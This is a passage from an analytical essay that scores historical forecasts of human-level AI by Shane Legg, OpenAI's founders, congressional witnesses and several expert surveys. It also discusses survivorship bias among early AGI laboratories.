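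Minimal AGI is a fair reading of "roughly human level", which Legg had never defined and had himself called vague, but it is not the only one. In 2023 TIME explained AGI as AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can, which is much closer to full AGI. On that reading, Legg's latest dates are roughly 2031 to 2034, several years after his original mean but still inside the interval he gave in 2009. The target in OpenAI's founding statement lies somewhere between minimal and full AGI, since it covers virtually every intellectual task but does not require genius.

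Legg has said that his forecast never changed, but a forecaster who repeats "50% by 2028" as 2028 approaches is becoming more optimistic. The 2011 curve put 43% of the probability before 2026, and those years passed without human-level AI. Of the remaining 57%, about 14 points fell in 2026 and 2027, and another 6 in 2028. In December 2025, the curve therefore implied a 25% chance by the beginning of 2028 and a 36% chance by the end of it. Legg's 50% was higher, so either he had grown more confident or he was now forecasting something easier.

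### What OpenAI's founders predicted in private

Sutskever's emails to Musk from June and July 2017, which OpenAI has published, contain forecasts with short deadlines.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at one-on-one Dota | July 2017 | Done in August 2017 |
| Completely solve adversarial examples | August 2017 | Still unsolved in June 2018 |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | ChatGPT, in November 2022 |
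| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | By 2026, on OpenAI's account |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Not yet |

Adversarial examples are inputs altered to fool a neural network. Brockman told Congress in 2018 that a printed patch on a stop sign could confuse a self-driving car, and that researchers still had to solve the problem.

Sutskever was nearly right about Dota, where his team could watch its program improve from day to day. He was far too optimistic when he predicted that a whole class of problems would be solved. The chatbots he predicted came about two years late, or roughly on time if GPT-3 in 2020 counts. Robotics, which he expected to be among the first problems solved, is now the furthest behind.

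His private schedule for AGI was 2023 to 2025. Those dates have passed, though he was not strictly wrong, because he claimed only that there would be a real chance of AGI by then. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. That period ends in January 2028. According to the wiki page *Timeline of AI timelines*, Musk tweeted in May 2022 that AGI would come by 2029, and Gary Marcus challenged him to a $100,000 bet.

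In July 2017 Sutskever also estimated that developers could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. That was an enormous sum for OpenAI, which had 600 graphics chips and wanted to spend up to $12 million on expanding to 5,000. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced that they intended to invest 50 times as much, $500 billion, in data centres over four years.

The comparison is not quite fair, because much of that hardware is for serving customers, and Sutskever was estimating what it would take to build AGI. His estimate of what AGI would "ultimately" cost is also hard to refute, because he gave no year and computing keeps getting cheaper, so it can come true simply because people wait. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a system that needed $160 billion of hardware in one year would need $10 billion two years later. But his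 estimate was much too low as a guide to what OpenAI would have to raise.

### The disagreement in Congress

At the June 2018 hearing, Barbara Comstock, who chaired it, said in her opening remarks that AGI was decades away. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates and advises for Congress, told members the same and added "if at all". But Brockman said that, given the pace of progress, nobody could confidently rule out AGI in the near term.

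Representative Daniel Lipinski then asked why they differed. According to the House Science Committee's transcript, Brockman answered that he was looking at measurable inputs, above all the growth of computing power. While that growth continued, he said, "we're in a fog". Persons replied that many experts were mildly sceptical because the problems were so complex. He thought human intelligence was particularly hard to imitate when nobody had properly defined or understood it.

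His last reason was weak. The lack of an agreed definition of intelligence has made it hard to say whether AGI has arrived, but it has done little to slow researchers, who have built systems that translate, program and hold conversations.

Neither Persons's forecast nor Brockman's has been proven wrong. "Decades" means at least two, so Persons would be wrong only if AGI came before 2038. Brockman ruled nothing out, so his statement could hardly turn out wrong. It was still the more useful advice for a legislator, who had to prepare for a range of dates. If she had planned on nothing much happening until 2038, she would have been badly prepared for the systems of 2026.

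Brockman made one numerical forecast. Returning to his analogy of a phone battery that now lasted 800 years, he said that in five more years it would last 100 million years, a further 125,000-fold rise. Epoch AI has measured fivefold yearly growth for leading language models, which comes to about 3,000-fold over five years. Growth continued, as he predicted, but his figure was about 40 times too high.

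### What the surveys predicted

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed the 100 most-cited living AI researchers for a 2014 paper. They asked about AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance of such AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Muehlhauser considered this the only survey up to then that had picked its experts by an objective standard and whose respondents were not mainly AGI enthusiasts or outsiders.

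A straight line between the first two answers gives the group a probability of about 13% for the end of 2026, compared with Legg's 50%. If human-level AI doesn't exist by then, the group's Brier score is about 0.02 and Legg's is 0.25. If it does, the group scores 0.76 and Legg still scores 0.25. The most-cited researchers are therefore ahead on the evidence so far, but they had far more to lose. (The definitions also differ, since many professions involve manual work that Legg's does not cover.)

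Muehlhauser tightened the definition for his own use, requiring a machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on an official American list, with no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. In 2016 he confidently predicted that nobody would build such a machine within ten years, and he was right. He was very unsure about the timing beyond that, with a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years.

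The largest early test of expert opinion was a 2016 survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts. She asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked the results in 2023. He found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and that only one result fell outside the experts' 90% intervals. (They had been sure that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds.)

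Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same questions, and the experts' forecasts were very inaccurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected, including three that AI had already reached when they answered. ChatGPT came out three months later and reached five more, which they had expected to take four to ten years.

| Milestone | Median in 2016 survey | Median in 2022 survey | Result |
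|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by early 2026 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026, on OpenAI's account |

Alexander suspects the good result of 2016 was partly luck. He thinks many researchers had no real model of progress and picked a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as six for something hard but possible. Researchers who answer this way will give a later date if asked again in a later year. Over the six years between the surveys, the median forecast became three years later, about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away.

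In the first survey, the median forecast for 15 of the 32 milestones was 2026, and Alexander counted six of them as done by 2023. AI has arguably met one of the other nine, learning to play an unfamiliar game as well as a human novice within minutes, at least for small games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Assembling any Lego set by hand looks unlikely to happen on time, because robots still struggle with objects they have not practised on. If OpenAI's recent mathematical results stand, the researchers' 2016 forecast for the theorem milestone was 40 years too late.

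The experts were also inconsistent about human-level AI. When Grace asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median answer was 2061. When she worded the question slightly differently, asking when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the median answer was 2138, 77 years later.

*Timeline of AI timelines* gives the median answer to the first question as about 2059 in a 2022 survey of 738 researchers. When AI Impacts asked it again in late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median dropped by twelve years to 2047. It had moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022.

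Older forecasts were no better. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some from as early as the 1950s. The experts contradicted each other, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier ones that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular joke that forecasters always expect AI just before their own deaths. Muehlhauser cites a note by AI Impacts on an error in their paper, so its finer comparisons deserve some caution, but the later surveys are consistent with its main conclusion.

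All this supports the founders' statement that the date was hard to predict. Legg was unusual because he did not keep moving his date back. In 1999 he expected human-level AI in 26 years, about as far away as most people put it, but by 2011 he expected it in 14.

### The labs that people forgot

People still read OpenAI's founding statement and Legg's blog because OpenAI and DeepMind succeeded. Other groups with the same aim are now little known. Vicarious, a Californian company that counted Musk among its investors, set out to build human-level AI in 2010, the year DeepMind was founded. It later turned to industrial robots, and a robotics company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, bought it in 2022. Goertzel has worked on OpenCog since 2008 without producing a system as general as ChatGPT.

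Suppose 20 such groups had started at about that time, each convinced that its own approach would lead to human-level AI. If two of them went on to build general systems, those two would look like excellent forecasters, even if all 20 had been guessing.

This weakens the forecast as evidence of good judgement, though it doesn't make it less true. Nearly everyone who starts an AGI laboratory is an optimist, and optimists seem to have good judgement whenever things go well. The founders predicted progress by the whole field, so anyone at Vicarious who expected the same was also right. The surviving record of forecasts has a similar bias. Muehlhauser quotes Grace's concern that optimists are more likely to enter the field and that predictions of short timelines are more likely to be published. Legg noticed a pressure in the other direction, since most AGI researchers he knew in 2009 kept the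 term "AGI" out of their papers for fear that colleagues would think them cranks.

The predictions that other optimists did not share are a better test of the founders' judgement. Most participants in the 2009 conference survey expected designs that integrate many components to contribute more to human-level AI than narrow techniques would. OpenAI's founders bet on deep learning, which produced today's general systems. They deserve more credit for that than for their optimism, though Google and Facebook had made the same bet by 2015 with much more money. The founders did no better than anyone else at predicting how deep learning would lead to a general system, since they expected it to happen through work on games and robots.

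OpenAI's success was also not obvious to people who knew it well. In December 2018, Musk told the other founders that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, their chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%". OpenAI then created a for-profit arm and raised billions, so his forecast of what would happen without such a change can't be tested.

In an essay OpenAI published in December 2025, on the tenth anniversary of its announcement, Altman described the original plan as "crazy, unlikely, and unprecedented" and recalled thinking that the work was worth doing "even with a small chance of success". This sounds more doubtful than the founding statement, which said that AI "will reach" human performance. Both can be sincere if he expected somebody to build human-level AI but doubted that OpenAI would. A founder also has an incentive to remember the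 odds as long, because that makes the achievement look greater.

After ten years he claimed only that OpenAI now had "a shot" at its mission, but he wrote that in the next ten the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence". Unlike the 2015 forecast, this one has a deadline, December 2035. If "almost certain" means 95%, his Brier score will be 0.0025 if he is right and 0.90 if he is wrong.
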